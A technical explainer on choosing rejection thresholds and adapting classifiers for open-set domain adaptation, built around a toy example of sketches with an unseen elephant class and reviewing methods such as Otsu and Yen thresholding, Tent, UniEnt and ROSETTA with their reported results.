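| 20% | 1 | 0.60 | 2.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.65 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 1 | 0.52 | 0.3% | 42% |

With 10 elephants among 500 sketches, a threshold of 0.65 wrongly rejects about 33 known sketches and misses fewer than one elephant on average, while a threshold of 0.52 wrongly rejects one known sketch and misses four elephants. The higher threshold may suit a shop where someone looks through the rejected sketches anyway.

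He, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Target Semantics Clustering via Text Representations for Robust Universal Domain Adaptation*, minimise the average of the two error rates, $\frac12[F_K(t) + 1 - F_U(t)]$. This average doesn't depend on the unseen share $\alpha$, and the best cut is where $f_K = f_U$. In a fitted two-part mixture, this is where the two curves cross when each has a weight of ½. This cut maximises *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the acceptance rate for known samples and the rejection rate for unseen ones. Choosing it implicitly treats accepting an unseen sample as $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as bad as rejecting a known one, which is 49 times at an unseen share of 2%.

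If the two curves have different widths, they cross twice. With standard deviations of 0.15 for the known sketches and 0.05 for the elephants, the crossings are at 0.60 and 0.33. A mixture model would assign a sketch with a score of 0.30 to the known classes, because the elephants' narrow curve is close to zero there. The threshold should be the crossing between the two means, which is 0.60 here.

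The engineer knows neither the densities nor the unseen share, so every practical rule relies on an assumption in their place:

| Rule | Data it uses | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | none | a score means the same in every task |
| Source quantile | source scores | known classes score alike in both domains |
| Extreme-value model | highest source entropies | the same, and the tail has a particular shape |
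| Gaussian mixture | target scores | two groups, each roughly bell-shaped |
| Otsu | target scores | two groups of similar size and spread |
| Li | target scores | two groups, with more spread around the higher mean |
| Yen | histogram of target scores | two groups that differ in how they fill the bins |

### Thresholds from outside the target

Some methods use a fixed threshold, such as *COCA*'s 0.55 for normalised entropy and OVANet's built-in 0.5. In the UniJDOT paper, Mussard and colleagues tried a range of fixed thresholds and found that the best one varied between datasets and between pairs of people within a dataset. It usually lay in a narrow interval that a search can easily miss.

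A source quantile is easy to compute, but using it as the threshold can reject many target samples from known classes. The engineer could choose the value that rejects 5% of held-out photographs, which is 0.82 if their scores are normally distributed with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05. If the scores of sketches from known classes are normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, the same threshold rejects 57% of those sketches. Mussard and colleagues make this objection to TNT, an earlier method that computes its threshold from the source.

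Xu and Klabjan (2021), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Extreme Value Theory*, model the upper tail of the source entropies instead. Extreme value theory describes the distribution of the largest values in big samples. They fit a generalised extreme-value distribution with location $l$, scale $s$ and shape $c$,

$$G(x) = \exp\left(-\Big(1+c\,\frac{x-l}{s}\Big)^{-1/c}\right),$$

and reject a target sample if its entropy $x$ gives $G(x) > 0.5$. With $l = 0.2$, $s = 0.1$ and $c = 0.1$, the rule rejects entropies above 0.237.

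The value 0.5 is itself a choice, which places the threshold at the median of the fitted distribution, although Xu and Klabjan present this as a way to avoid a manual threshold. If the tail consists of the 10% of photographs with the highest entropy and the model fits well, the rule rejects about 5% of all photographs, much as an ordinary quantile cutoff would. Their description does not specify the size of the tail, which largely determines the threshold.

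On digits, the method's accuracy averaged over the known classes and the unknown class was 92.8%, compared with 85.2% for the best earlier method. When Xu and Klabjan replaced the extreme-value model with a binary classifier, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. They did not compare the extreme-value model with a threshold set at a simple source quantile, so the benefit of modelling the tail remains unclear. On VisDA, the method rejected 88.3% of the unseen samples, compared with 88.1% for Saito and colleagues' extra output, and its advantage came from the known classes.

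The toy shop could not copy this method directly, because Xu and Klabjan also train on source images from additional "unknown" classes, such as the digits 4 to 6 when 0 to 3 are known and 7 to 9 are unseen. This training raises the entropy of unfamiliar images before they apply the threshold.

### Thresholds from the target's own scores

Using the sketches' scores avoids the mismatch with the photographs, but the threshold then depends on separating two groups of scores without labels. A Gaussian mixture does this by fitting two bell curves and their weights. Confidences often fit this model badly because those of known samples tend to bunch just below 1, with a long tail of lower values. The second curve may then fit the scores of oddly drawn cats instead of those of elephants. The fit also needs a lower limit on the variances, since a curve centred on a single score can otherwise become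 arbitrarily narrow and tall.

Otsu's rule, published in 1979 for separating dark from light pixels, needs no curves. It tries every cut and keeps the one with the largest *between-class variance*,

$$\sigma_b^2(t) = \omega_0\,\omega_1\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2,$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of samples below and above the cut, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their means. Take ten sketches with confidences 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.55, 0.50, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.40. The cuts around the gap give these values:

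| Rejected | Mean of rejected | Mean of accepted | Between-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest 4 | 0.458 | 0.847 | 0.036 |
| lowest 5 | 0.476 | 0.906 | 0.046 |
| lowest 6 | 0.540 | 0.918 | 0.034 |

Otsu's rule correctly cuts in the gap between 0.55 and 0.86, but it can miss a clear gap when one group is small. Suppose 95% of the sketches belong to known classes, with confidences spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, and the other 5% are elephants at 0.4. Cutting in the gap gives a between-class variance of 0.0076, but cutting at 0.77 gives 0.0133. Otsu's rule therefore rejects 42% of the known sketches along with every elephant. The factor $\omega_0\omega_1$ is largest for an even split, so a small group has little influence on the threshold.

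*A Generalization of Otsu's Method and Minimum Error Thresholding* (Barron, 2020) explains this behaviour by deriving several rules from one Gaussian mixture model. Otsu's rule is the limit in which both groups have the same tiny variance. Minimum error thresholding is the opposite extreme, in which each group's variance is estimated only from its own samples. This method can fail by putting the cut at one end and fitting nearly all the samples with a single Gaussian. With a very strong prior on the share of samples below the cut, the model becomes a percentile rule, which works only if that share is right.

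Barron's own method lies between these extremes. It had an F1-score of 88.8 at separating ink from paper in photographs of handwritten documents, compared with 87.2 for Otsu's rule, 76.8 for the percentile rule and 60.4 for minimum error thresholding. The best possible single threshold for each image scored 90.7. Barron tuned the method's four settings on eight labelled images, so the toy shop would need a substitute for those labels.

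Li's rule also compares each score with its group mean, but minimises the sum of $x\log(x/\mu)$ instead of the sum of squared distances. A deviation of a given size is therefore penalised less when the group mean is higher. Li's rule splits the ten confidences in the same place as Otsu's rule.

Yen's rule uses only the shares $p_b$ of samples in the bins of a histogram. With $P$ as the total share below the cut, it maximises

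$$-\log\sum_{b\,\text{below}}\Big(\frac{p_b}{P}\Big)^2 - \log\sum_{b\,\text{above}}\Big(\frac{p_b}{1-P}\Big)^2.$$

If every sample has its own bin, this equals $\log n_0 + \log n_1$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ count the samples on each side. The maximum is then at the median, regardless of where the gap is. With eight cats and two elephants in ten separate bins, Yen's rule rejects three of the cats along with the elephants. If the eight cats share one bin near 1, it rejects only the elephants. The rule may therefore suit classifiers that give most known samples a confidence close to 1. Mussard and colleagues report that using more bins than samples did no harm in their experiments, but an engineer whose classifier gives more varied confidences should test several bin widths.

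### A target without unseen classes

Now suppose the target contains only the first five of the ten sketches, all from known classes. Otsu's rule still cuts:

| Rejected | Between-class variance |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.00053 |
| 0.88 and 0.86 | 0.00086 |
| 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 | 0.00077 |
| all except 0.95 | 0.00048 |

Otsu's rule rejects two good sketches because it always makes a cut, choosing the best one available. *Fast OTSU Thresholding Using Bisection Method* (2025) states that the rule's only prior assumption about the underlying distributions is that two distinct classes exist. Li's rule rejects the same two sketches, and Yen's rejects either two or three if each sketch has its own bin.

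The between-class variance is about 50 times smaller for the five sketches than for all ten, but it depends on the units of the score. Dividing it by the total variance gives a ratio without units, which differs much less between the two cases, at 0.96 for the ten sketches and 0.81 for the five. Perfectly evenly spread scores have a ratio of 0.75, so a high ratio is weak evidence for two groups.

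UniJDOT runs this risk whenever a training batch contains only known samples. At test time it uses a stored threshold, either the last one from training or one computed on a larger validation batch. The larger batch makes the threshold more stable, but that batch can still contain only known samples.

### The time-series benchmark

*A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues, September 2026) tested how much automatic thresholds help existing methods. "Source-free" methods adapt a trained classifier without access to the source data. The benchmark uses the same movement and sleep data as the UniJDOT experiments (HAR, HHAR and Sleep-EDF). It combines four adaptation methods with four networks designed for time series and three *foundation models*, which are networks pretrained on large collections of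 time series.

Three of the methods, GLC, GLC++ and LEAD, normally reject samples whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. The benchmark compares the best fixed threshold from a search with one that Yen's rule computes after adaptation from the confidences on the unlabelled target training data. The computed threshold then stays the same for all test samples. Each result is an average over ten pairs of domains and ten random starts.

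With fixed thresholds, performance was far more sensitive to the threshold's value on time series than on images. For GLC on Office images, the H-score stayed high over a wide range of thresholds. On HAR with a convolutional network, it rose gradually between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, then dropped abruptly to zero. With two of the foundation models, Mantis and Chronos, it was near zero over most of the range and had one sharp peak. Mussard and colleagues suggest that noisier features make the confidences of known and unseen samples overlap more.

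The automatic threshold raised the H-score in 58 of the 63 combinations of these three methods with a network and a dataset, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The table shows some of the largest and smallest effects, along with two of the decreases.

| Dataset | Method and network | Fixed threshold | Yen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | GLC++, Mantis | 8.5 | 59.6 |
| HAR | GLC, Mantis | 37.6 | 53.4 |
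| HAR | GLC, convolutional | 42.0 | 46.2 |
| Sleep-EDF | LEAD, convolutional | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| HHAR | GLC++, Chronos | 40.2 | 25.3 |
| Sleep-EDF | GLC, TFE (frequency-based) | 39.1 | 24.5 |

The 51-point gain for GLC++ with Mantis mostly reflects the fixed threshold's very poor performance. The search tried only 20 combinations of settings, and the settings it chose had to work on new pairs of people. The losses of about 15 points are also substantial, and they contradict the paper's conclusion that the automatic threshold improves performance across all methods and networks.

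The choice of rule matters less here than in UniJDOT. For GLC on HAR, Mussard and colleagues compared three rules on five networks. Yen's scored highest on three, Otsu's on one and Li's on one. Within UniJDOT, Yen's had a clear lead on two of the three datasets:

| Rule in UniJDOT | HAR | HHAR | Sleep-EDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen | 62 | 53 | 51 |
| Otsu | 55 | 40 | 48 |
| Li | 50 | 38 | 47 |
| Triangle | 41 | 34 | 30 |

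The triangle rule draws a line from the histogram's peak to its far end and sets the threshold at the bin furthest below the line.

Although Yen's rule needs no labels, the benchmark selects the methods' settings by their H-scores on labelled target data from three to five validation pairs per dataset. The fixed thresholds also benefited from this selection and still did worse, which supports the automatic rule. But the results do not show how well the complete methods would work for an engineer with no labelled target data. Every test pair also has an unseen class, so the benchmark cannot reveal false splits.

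### A better score and an estimated share

He and colleagues improve the score before they set the threshold. Their method, TASC, uses CLIP, which can compare images with words. TASC starts with the source class names and random nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. It then repeatedly replaces or drops nouns to find a set that gives confident predictions on the target images, spread fairly evenly across the nouns. In the toy shop, the search might keep "cat", "dog" and "horse" and add "elephant".

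The resulting score, UniMS, rewards similarity to shared classes and penalises similarity to new ones:

$$\text{UniMS}(x) = \max_i\,(1-e^S_i)\,\text{sim}(x,w_i) - \max_j\,e^T_j\,\text{sim}(x,v_j).$$

Here $w_i$ are the source class names, $v_j$ are the target nouns, and sim is the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. The weight $e^S_i$ is the normalised entropy of CLIP's prediction when it classifies source name $i$ among the target nouns, so it is low if the name has a clear counterpart. The weight $e^T_j$ is the same entropy when CLIP classifies target noun $j$ among the source names, so it should be high for "elephant".

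Suppose the weights are 0.05 for the three shared classes and 0.8 for "elephant". A sketched cat has a similarity of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.20 to "elephant", so its score is $0.266 - 0.160 = 0.106$. A sketched elephant has a similarity of 0.24 to "horse" and 0.30 to "elephant", so its score is $0.228 - 0.240 = -0.012$. The two scores differ by 0.118, while the sketches' highest similarities to a source class differ by only 0.04.

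TASC then fits a Gaussian mixture to these scores, with the weight of the unseen group fixed at the share of target nouns that are new, which would be ¼ here. This weight depends on the number of classes, so it would still be ¼ if only 2% of the sketches showed elephants. To choose the threshold, TASC resets both weights to ½, which gives the cut for balanced accuracy.

On Office and Office-Home, UniMS raised the average AUROC from 0.948 for plain similarity to 0.962. Fixing the mixture weights raised the average H-score from 88.5 to 90.2. Most of this gain came from an Office-Home split with 50 unseen classes and ten shared ones, where the H-score rose from 84.9 to 89.4. In the open-set tests on Office, the H-score fell slightly, from 96.3 to 96.1. As with ZOC, CLIP may have seen the "unseen" classes in its training data, which would help both the score and the search for nouns.

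He and colleagues also tested targets without unseen classes, but we can learn little about false rejections from the results. Switching to UniMS left the accuracies exactly the same, which suggests that He and colleagues did not apply the rejection step in these tests.

### Quantiles of early target batches

CLIP is too large for many small devices. *GMM-COMET* (Schlachter and Yang, 2026) is a method for compact networks that receive target data in batches, from one domain after another. Schlachter and Yang model each known class as a Gaussian in feature space and consider two scores. The first is the *Mahalanobis distance* from a sample to the nearest class centre, which adjusts for the spread of that class in each direction. The second is the normalised entropy of the sample's likelihoods under the different classes.

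They found that distance works better with few, well-separated classes, and entropy with overlapping ones. They used distance for CIFAR-10-C, and entropy for CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet. An elephant far from every class but slightly closer to horses could have low entropy, so distance seems safer for the toy shop's three classes if the sketches form clear clusters.

For both scores, higher values mean less familiar samples. GMM-COMET computes two quantiles in each of the first 50 batches and averages each over the batches to get a lower and an upper threshold. For CIFAR, it uses the 25% and 75% quantiles. During adaptation, samples below the lower threshold get a known class as their pseudo-label, samples above the upper one get "unknown", and the method ignores the rest. At test time, it rejects samples that score above the midpoint of the two thresholds, for example above 0.4 if the thresholds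 are 0.2 and 0.6.

If the scores have a symmetric distribution, the halfway point is the median, and the method rejects half of the target samples whatever classes they come from. A skewed distribution can give a more sensible threshold. The thresholds also stay fixed after the first 50 batches, so the first type of image corruption determines the thresholds for all later types.

Schlachter and Yang tested GMM-COMET on targets with no unseen classes. Its accuracy was 59.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 38.4% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 46.2% and 19.1% for the unadapted model with an entropy threshold. Adaptation therefore helped despite the risk of false rejections. A rejected sample counts as an error here, so the method rejected at most 40% of the CIFAR-10-C samples, but the accuracy does not show the exact share.

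### Test for a second group before splitting

A safer procedure first checks whether the scores form more than one group. RAINCOAT, an earlier method for time series, tests each target batch for two peaks, though Mussard and colleagues left it out of their comparison because of problems reproducing it. A standard choice is *Hartigans' dip test*, whose null hypothesis is that the distribution has a single peak. With $F_N$ as the cumulative distribution of the $N$ observed scores, the test statistic is

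$$\text{Dip}(F_N) = \inf_{G\ \text{with one peak}}\ \sup_x\,|F_N(x)-G(x)|.$$

The dip statistic measures how far the distribution of scores is from the closest distribution with one peak, and it never exceeds 0.25. *Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire* (2023) notes that the test makes no assumption about the shape of that peak, an advantage over checking whether two Gaussians fit better than one. *Z-Dip* (2025) standardises the statistic so that one significance threshold works for any sample size.

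The dip test can easily miss a rare class. For two tight, distant groups, the dip is about half the share of the smaller one. If 10 of 500 sketches are elephants, the dip is therefore about 0.01, but the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 0.02. The test would miss the elephants even if their scores were perfectly separate from the rest. Two groups of equal size and spread also merge into one peak if their means are at most two standard deviations apart.

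A significant result doesn't prove that a class is new either, because neat and careless drawings of cats could form two separate peaks. The number of peaks also depends on the scale of the score. If the logits behind a yes-or-no output have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the logits have one peak but the outputs have two, near 0.02 and 0.98, so the engineer should run the test on the logits too.

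Another option is to compare the distributions of predicted labels in the two domains. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proves that, under label shift and some further conditions, these distributions are the same if and only if the class proportions are the same. This comparison is useful for the second catalogue, but it can't distinguish new elephants from an increase in cats. For the sketches, the change in drawing style could also make the distributions differ.

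The engineer can also estimate how often a rule splits a set that contains only known classes by applying it to sets of held-out photographs altered to look like sketches. If Otsu's ratio for the real sketches is no higher than for most of these sets, there is little reason to split the sketches. The check is less reliable when the altered photographs don't closely match the drawing style of the real sketches.

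If the engineer can label a few sketches, the best ones to label first are those with the lowest familiarity scores. In the first example, which has ten elephants among 500 sketches, about six sketches score below 0.5, and about five of those show elephants. If the ten lowest-scoring sketches all show cats, dogs or horses, accepting the whole target will probably do less harm than an automatic split.

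## Adapt the model without absorbing the unseen classes

The engineer usually needs to adapt the classifier before its scores are useful, but adaptation changes the scores that every threshold is applied to. Two common methods, aligning the features of the two domains and making predictions more confident, treat every sketch as if it belonged to a known class.

### Aligning everything hides the elephants

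If a feature extractor aligns the domains perfectly, the features of the sketches have the same distribution as those of the photographs, and any detector that scores a sample by its features flags the same share of both. A detector that flags at most 1% of the photographs therefore flags at most five of 500 sketches. If 100 of those sketches show elephants, it misses at least 95 of them.

Practical methods often match only part of the distribution, such as the mean. Suppose each image has a single feature, which averages 0 for photographs, 2 for sketches of known classes and 6 for sketches of elephants. If 20% of the sketches show elephants, the sketches average 2.8. Subtracting 2.8 from every sketch's feature to match the photographs' mean moves the average for known classes to −0.8 and the average for elephants to 3.2. If half of the sketches show elephants, the sketches average 4, and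 subtracting 4 moves the two averages to −2 and 2, equally far from the photographs' average.

This kind of alignment can still help with real features, which have many dimensions. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that only recomputes the means and variances in the network's normalisation layers from each incoming batch. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C rose from 53.3% to 57.2% and AUROC from 0.61 to 0.72, even though half of each batch came from unseen classes. Matching means and variances probably removed much of the corruption that all the images shared.

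The obvious improvement is to align only the samples judged to be known. In the example, this subtracts 2, which puts the known sketches at 0 and the elephants at 4. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, use this idea for a stream of images whose type of corruption keeps changing. Their method, DOCO, freezes the network and learns eight additional input vectors, called prompts. For each batch, it splits the samples with k-means according to their distance from the known classes. It then updates the prompts to reduce

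$$\lVert \mu_K-\mu_S\rVert + \lVert \sigma_K-\sigma_S\rVert + \beta R,$$

where $\mu_K$ and $\sigma_K$ are the mean and standard deviation of the accepted samples' features, and $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are those of the source. The term $R$ penalises changes in how similar the accepted samples are to each other. Without it, a batch of only cats and dogs would have to match an average that includes horses.

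DOCO also applies the updated prompts to the flagged samples, since they have the same corruption. This can bring a wrongly flagged cat back towards the photographed cats, while an elephant should remain far away. On ImageNet-C with six sets of unseen images, DOCO raised average accuracy from 49.8% to 61.5% and AUROC from 0.68 to 0.83.

The ablation uses an H-score that combines accuracy with AUROC instead of the rejection rate. The score was 56.4 without adaptation, 64.0 with alignment of the whole batch, 67.6 with the similarity term added, and 70.1 for the full method. Splitting the batch without correcting the flagged samples raised the score from 64.0 to 65.1 without the similarity term, but lowered it from 67.6 to 65.9 with the term. With the correction, splitting raised the score in both cases, to 68.5 without the term and 70.1 with it.

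### Lower entropy makes every prediction confident

DOCO is an example of *test-time adaptation*, which updates a trained model on target data as they arrive. The best-known method of this kind is Tent, from 2021. It lowers the average entropy of the predictions by adjusting the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers. The derivative of entropy with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial l_j} = -p_j(\log p_j + H),$$

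so lowering entropy raises the logits of classes with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. For an elephant with logits (1.2, 1.0, 0.8), the probabilities are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and $e^{-H}$ is 0.34. Only the cat logit rises. Repeated updates would turn the elephant into a confident cat, exactly as they would a badly drawn cat with the same logits.

A natural remedy is to lower entropy for some samples and raise it for others. Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*, write the general loss as

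$$L = \sum_{x\ \text{accepted}} H(x) - a\sum_{x\ \text{flagged}} H(x).$$

With $a=0$ the model ignores flagged samples, and with $a>0$ it learns to spread their probability across the classes.

DANCE, a 2020 method for universal adaptation, lowers the entropy of predictions for some target samples and raises it for others, and also clusters target samples with their neighbours. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* reports that DANCE had an H-score of 84.7 on Office but only 42.8 on VisDA, where it recognised 69.2% of the known samples and rejected 31.0% of the unseen ones. UniEnt, from 2024, also lowers entropy for some samples and raises it for others, but does so at test time. It uses the original, frozen network to compare each sample with the source classes, and splits the similarities with a Gaussian mixture. It also keeps the average prediction over the batch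 spread across the classes, so that the model does not assign everything to one class.

### Accuracy can rise while detection gets worse

Li and Shelhamer measured both effects on CIFAR-10-C, with equally corrupted house numbers (SVHN-C) as the unseen classes. Half of each batch came from the unseen classes, and they reset the model after each of the 15 types of corruption. They tested Tent, UniEnt, and three methods that try to update only on reliable samples. SoTTA uses high-confidence samples, OSTTA skips samples whose confidence falls after an update, and SAR skips those with high entropy or unstable gradients.

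They also tried replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid output for each class. Like OVANet's yes-or-no outputs, these can all be low for the same image. Retraining the last layer on source data kept accuracy on clean images at 93.9%.

| Method | Known accuracy (%) | AUROC | Unseen accepted when 95% of known are accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7 | 0.779 | 79 |
| Tent | 85.3 | 0.700 | 83 |
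| SoTTA | 86.3 | 0.681 | 89 |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 0.745 | 80 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 0.809 | 75 |
| UniEnt | 84.6 | 0.872 | 61 |
| No adaptation, sigmoid | 81.5 | 0.806 | 75 |
| Tent, sigmoid | 85.1 | 0.830 | 72 |

SoTTA has the highest accuracy on known classes but the worst detection. UniEnt's accuracy is less than two points lower, and it ranks the samples much better, although it still accepts 61% of the unseen ones at this threshold. Sigmoid outputs were better at detection by 0.027 before adaptation and by 0.130 after adaptation with Tent, so most of the final advantage comes from how the two kinds of output respond to the updates.

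The choice of score matters for sigmoid outputs. Tent with these outputs averaged 61.4% across known accuracy and unseen rejection with the best threshold on entropy, and 74.8% with the largest probability as the score.

The filters inside these methods were unreliable. SAR's filter rejected only 9% of the unseen samples, and OSTTA's rejected 53%. UniEnt's filter rejected 77%, but only 68.5% of the known samples were both accepted and correctly classified. The average of these two rates was 72.8% with UniEnt's filter and 77.4% with a simple entropy threshold on the same adapted model.

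Tent, however, barely changed detection when the unseen classes resembled the known ones. With CIFAR-100-C as the unseen data, its AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.776 without adaptation, and its accuracy on the known classes rose to 87.2%. UniEnt's AUROC was only 0.815. Similar images may disturb the adaptation less, but they are harder to detect.

### ImageNet and changing shares of unseen data

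The methods did much worse on ImageNet-C, where the unseen images came from ImageNet-O with the same corruptions. Here Li and Shelhamer did not reset the model between corruptions, and they varied the unseen share of each batch. The last row uses a vision transformer, and the others use a ResNet-50. Each cell gives the results for unseen shares of 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Method | Known accuracy (%) | AUROC |
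|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2 / 18.2 / 18.2 | 0.44 / 0.44 / 0.44 |
| Tent | 7.2 / 5.6 / 4.0 | 0.45 / 0.43 / 0.39 |
| Tent, sigmoid | 8.3 / 7.0 / 5.8 | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.45 |
| OSTTA | 40.1 / 38.3 / 35.0 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.42 |
| UniEnt | 36.7 / 35.5 / 32.4 | 0.47 / 0.50 / 0.54 |
| SAR, transformer | 54.4 / 53.7 / 55.6 | 0.69 / 0.69 / 0.71 |

OSTTA and UniEnt roughly doubled the ResNet's accuracy, but no ResNet method in the table was much better than chance at ranking known samples above unseen ones. Tent lost most of the accuracy, even with sigmoid outputs. It reached only 9.6% even without unseen classes, so they were not the only cause.

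Li and Shelhamer write that all detection metrics worsen as the unseen share grows, but UniEnt's AUROC rises from 0.47 to 0.54. Accuracy on known classes falls for every ResNet method. The transformer was more stable, but we don't have its results before adaptation, so we can't tell how much SAR contributed.

They also placed one, two or three batches of images from only unseen classes between the known batches. As the number of consecutive unseen batches increased, UniEnt's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5% and OSTTA's AUROC fell from 0.44 to 0.39. In one of these tests, the loss fell by an average of 0.018 on unseen batches and 0.004 on known ones. This suggests the model was becoming more confident in its predictions for unseen classes, although both changes were small compared with their variation.

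ImageNet-R is closer to the toy shop example because it contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known objects. The ranking of the methods changed completely on this dataset. SoTTA had an AUROC of 0.78, while UniEnt had 0.39, much worse than chance. The engineer should therefore not choose a method for pencil sketches based on its results on blurred photographs.

### Known samples trained as unseen

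Raising entropy is harmful when the flagged sample actually belongs to a known class. Lee and colleagues counted these mistakes for UniEnt on CIFAR-100-C, with corrupted textures as the unseen data, and found that more than half of the known samples received the loss meant for unseen ones. They attribute this to the frozen source network, which has never adapted to the corruptions and gives many known images low similarity.

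Using the adapting network as the filter worked well for the first 300 batches, which covered three types of corruption, but then errors accumulated. Once the network had learned to make uncertain predictions for an image from a known class, that uncertainty led it to flag similar images again. The transport couplings discussed earlier can create the same kind of feedback loop.

Their solution uses the adapting network together with a slowly changing average of its past weights. Both compare a sample's entropy with $0.4\log k$, which is 0.44 for the toy shop's three classes:

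| Entropy in the adapting network | Entropy in the averaged network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.44 | any | lower entropy, with weight $\exp(0.44-H_{\text{avg}})$ |
| at least 0.44 | below 0.44 | none |
| at least 0.44 | at least 0.44 | raise entropy |

If the adapting network gives a sketch of a cat an entropy of 0.83 but the averaged network gives it 0.27, training skips the sketch. If both networks give it 0.83, training still pushes the sketch towards the unseen classes.

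On CIFAR-100-C with house numbers as the unseen data, Tent's accuracy fell to 20.8% when the model was never reset. Filtering with only the adapting network gave 26.3%, filtering with only the averaged network gave 55.8%, and filtering with both gave 58.3% with an AUROC of 0.98. Combining the predictions of both networks with those of the source network raised accuracy to 62.6%.

Adaptation can improve a model even when some of the training signals are wrong. In the test with textures, UniEnt raised accuracy from 53.3% to 57.0% and AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74. The two-filter method reached 62.8% and 0.95, which suggests that wrong signals limited UniEnt's gains.

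### Confidence from longer feature vectors

Zhao and colleagues identify another problem with lowering entropy. With fixed class weights, the network can raise a logit by turning the feature vector towards the class's weight vector or by making the feature vector longer. If an elephant image has logits (2, 1, 0), with the first for cat, doubling the length of its feature vector gives (4, 2, 0). The predicted probability of cat rises from 0.67 to 0.87, although the vector's direction has not changed.

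They argue that entropy minimisation mainly makes the vectors longer. On CIFAR-10-C, the lengths were stable without adaptation and grew during entropy minimisation, for images from both known and unseen classes. These measurements support the argument but do not prove it, because the formula also allows the vectors to change direction.

Their method, ROSETTA, replaces entropy maximisation with two other losses:

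$$L_{\text{ang}} = 1-\cos(a,\mu_c), \qquad L_{\text{norm}} = \lVert a\rVert_1.$$

Here $a$ is a sample's feature vector and $\mu_c$ is a running average of the features of accepted samples predicted to be class $c$. The angular loss applies to accepted samples and does not depend on the length of $a$. The norm loss applies to flagged samples and shortens their feature vectors, which usually lowers the logits. ROSETTA limits the growth in feature length but does not remove its cause, because it still minimises entropy on accepted samples.

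The ablation adds the parts to Tent one at a time. Each cell gives known accuracy and AUROC.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.4 / 0.654 | 54.7 / 0.650 |
| Entropy minimisation on accepted samples | 85.0 / 0.818 | 59.3 / 0.861 |
| With the angular loss | 85.7 / 0.856 | 60.9 / 0.860 |
| With both new losses | 84.3 / 0.938 | 59.2 / 0.918 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from restricting entropy minimisation to accepted samples, with a term that keeps the average prediction spread out. The angular loss adds a little more, while the norm loss improves detection but lowers accuracy by more than a point. The complete method is only slightly ahead of UniEnt, which had 84.3% and 0.923 on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, ROSETTA had 48.0% and 0.574, and UniEnt had 47.5% and 0.563.

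ROSETTA has a clearer advantage over UniEnt when there are no unseen classes, because it never pushes wrongly flagged samples towards an even prediction across the classes. In that setting, its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 47.0%, compared with 44.5% for UniEnt and 45.9% for Tent. On CIFAR-10-C, however, Tent had the highest accuracy at 85.9%, compared with 84.0% for ROSETTA.

In theory, unseen samples should have shorter features than known ones, but an observation in the appendix shows that they had longer ones at the start of adaptation. Zhao and colleagues do not establish why. An engineer should therefore not use feature length alone to make the first split.

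### Separate the samples gradually

If the first split is unreliable, a method can begin with the easiest samples. STA (2019) estimates how similar each target sample is to each source class. It then trains a classifier to separate known from unseen samples, using only the target samples with very high or very low similarity.

JAUA, the method in *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, instead adds known samples to the alignment over up to 20 rounds. A support vector machine provides the first pseudo-labels and marks a sample as unseen if its highest class score is below a threshold. In round $t$ of $T$, JAUA selects up to

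$$M_t = \left\lceil \frac{t}{T}\max(m_1,\dots,m_k)\right\rceil$$

samples from each known class, where $m_j$ is the number with pseudo-label $j$. Suppose the classifier labels 200 sketches as cats, 120 as dogs and 80 as horses. JAUA uses ten of each in the first round, and 100 cats, 100 dogs and all 80 horses in the tenth. The text says that it selects samples in ascending order of confidence, but the formula puts the most confident first, which fits the method's purpose.

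JAUA then adjusts one linear projection for each domain to bring the joint distributions of features and labels closer together. It measures the difference between them with a chi-square divergence, which averages the ratio of source to target density. It updates the classifier and pseudo-labels before the next round. Samples marked as unseen stay out of the alignment, but JAUA can accept them in a later round. Later rounds use nearly all the accepted samples, including any elephants that the classifier still labels as horses. The schedule gives the model time to correct such errors but does not guarantee that it will.

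JAUA had the highest average H-scores in its comparison, with 91.1 on Office, 75.4 on Office-Home and 62.0 on VisDA, but it led the next best methods by only 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 points. The ablation removes individual loss terms but keeps the gradual schedule, so it doesn't show how much the schedule helps. A grid search set the threshold separately for each dataset, at values from −0.5 to 0.5. An engineer without target labels would need another way to choose it.

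### Prototypes and less convenient batches

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, use two signals to split each batch. The first is the angle between a sample's features in the frozen source network and the nearest class weight vector. The second is an uncertainty score computed from the adapting network's logits:

$$U = \frac{k}{\sum_j \big(\log(1+e^{l_j})+1\big)}.$$

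Unlike softmax, this score depends on the overall level of the logits, so it is 0.33 for (4, 1, 0) and 0.80 for (0, −3, −4). The method, UAPA, rescales $U$ to the range 0 to 1 within each batch, so the most uncertain sample always scores about 1, even if every sketch in it shows a cat.

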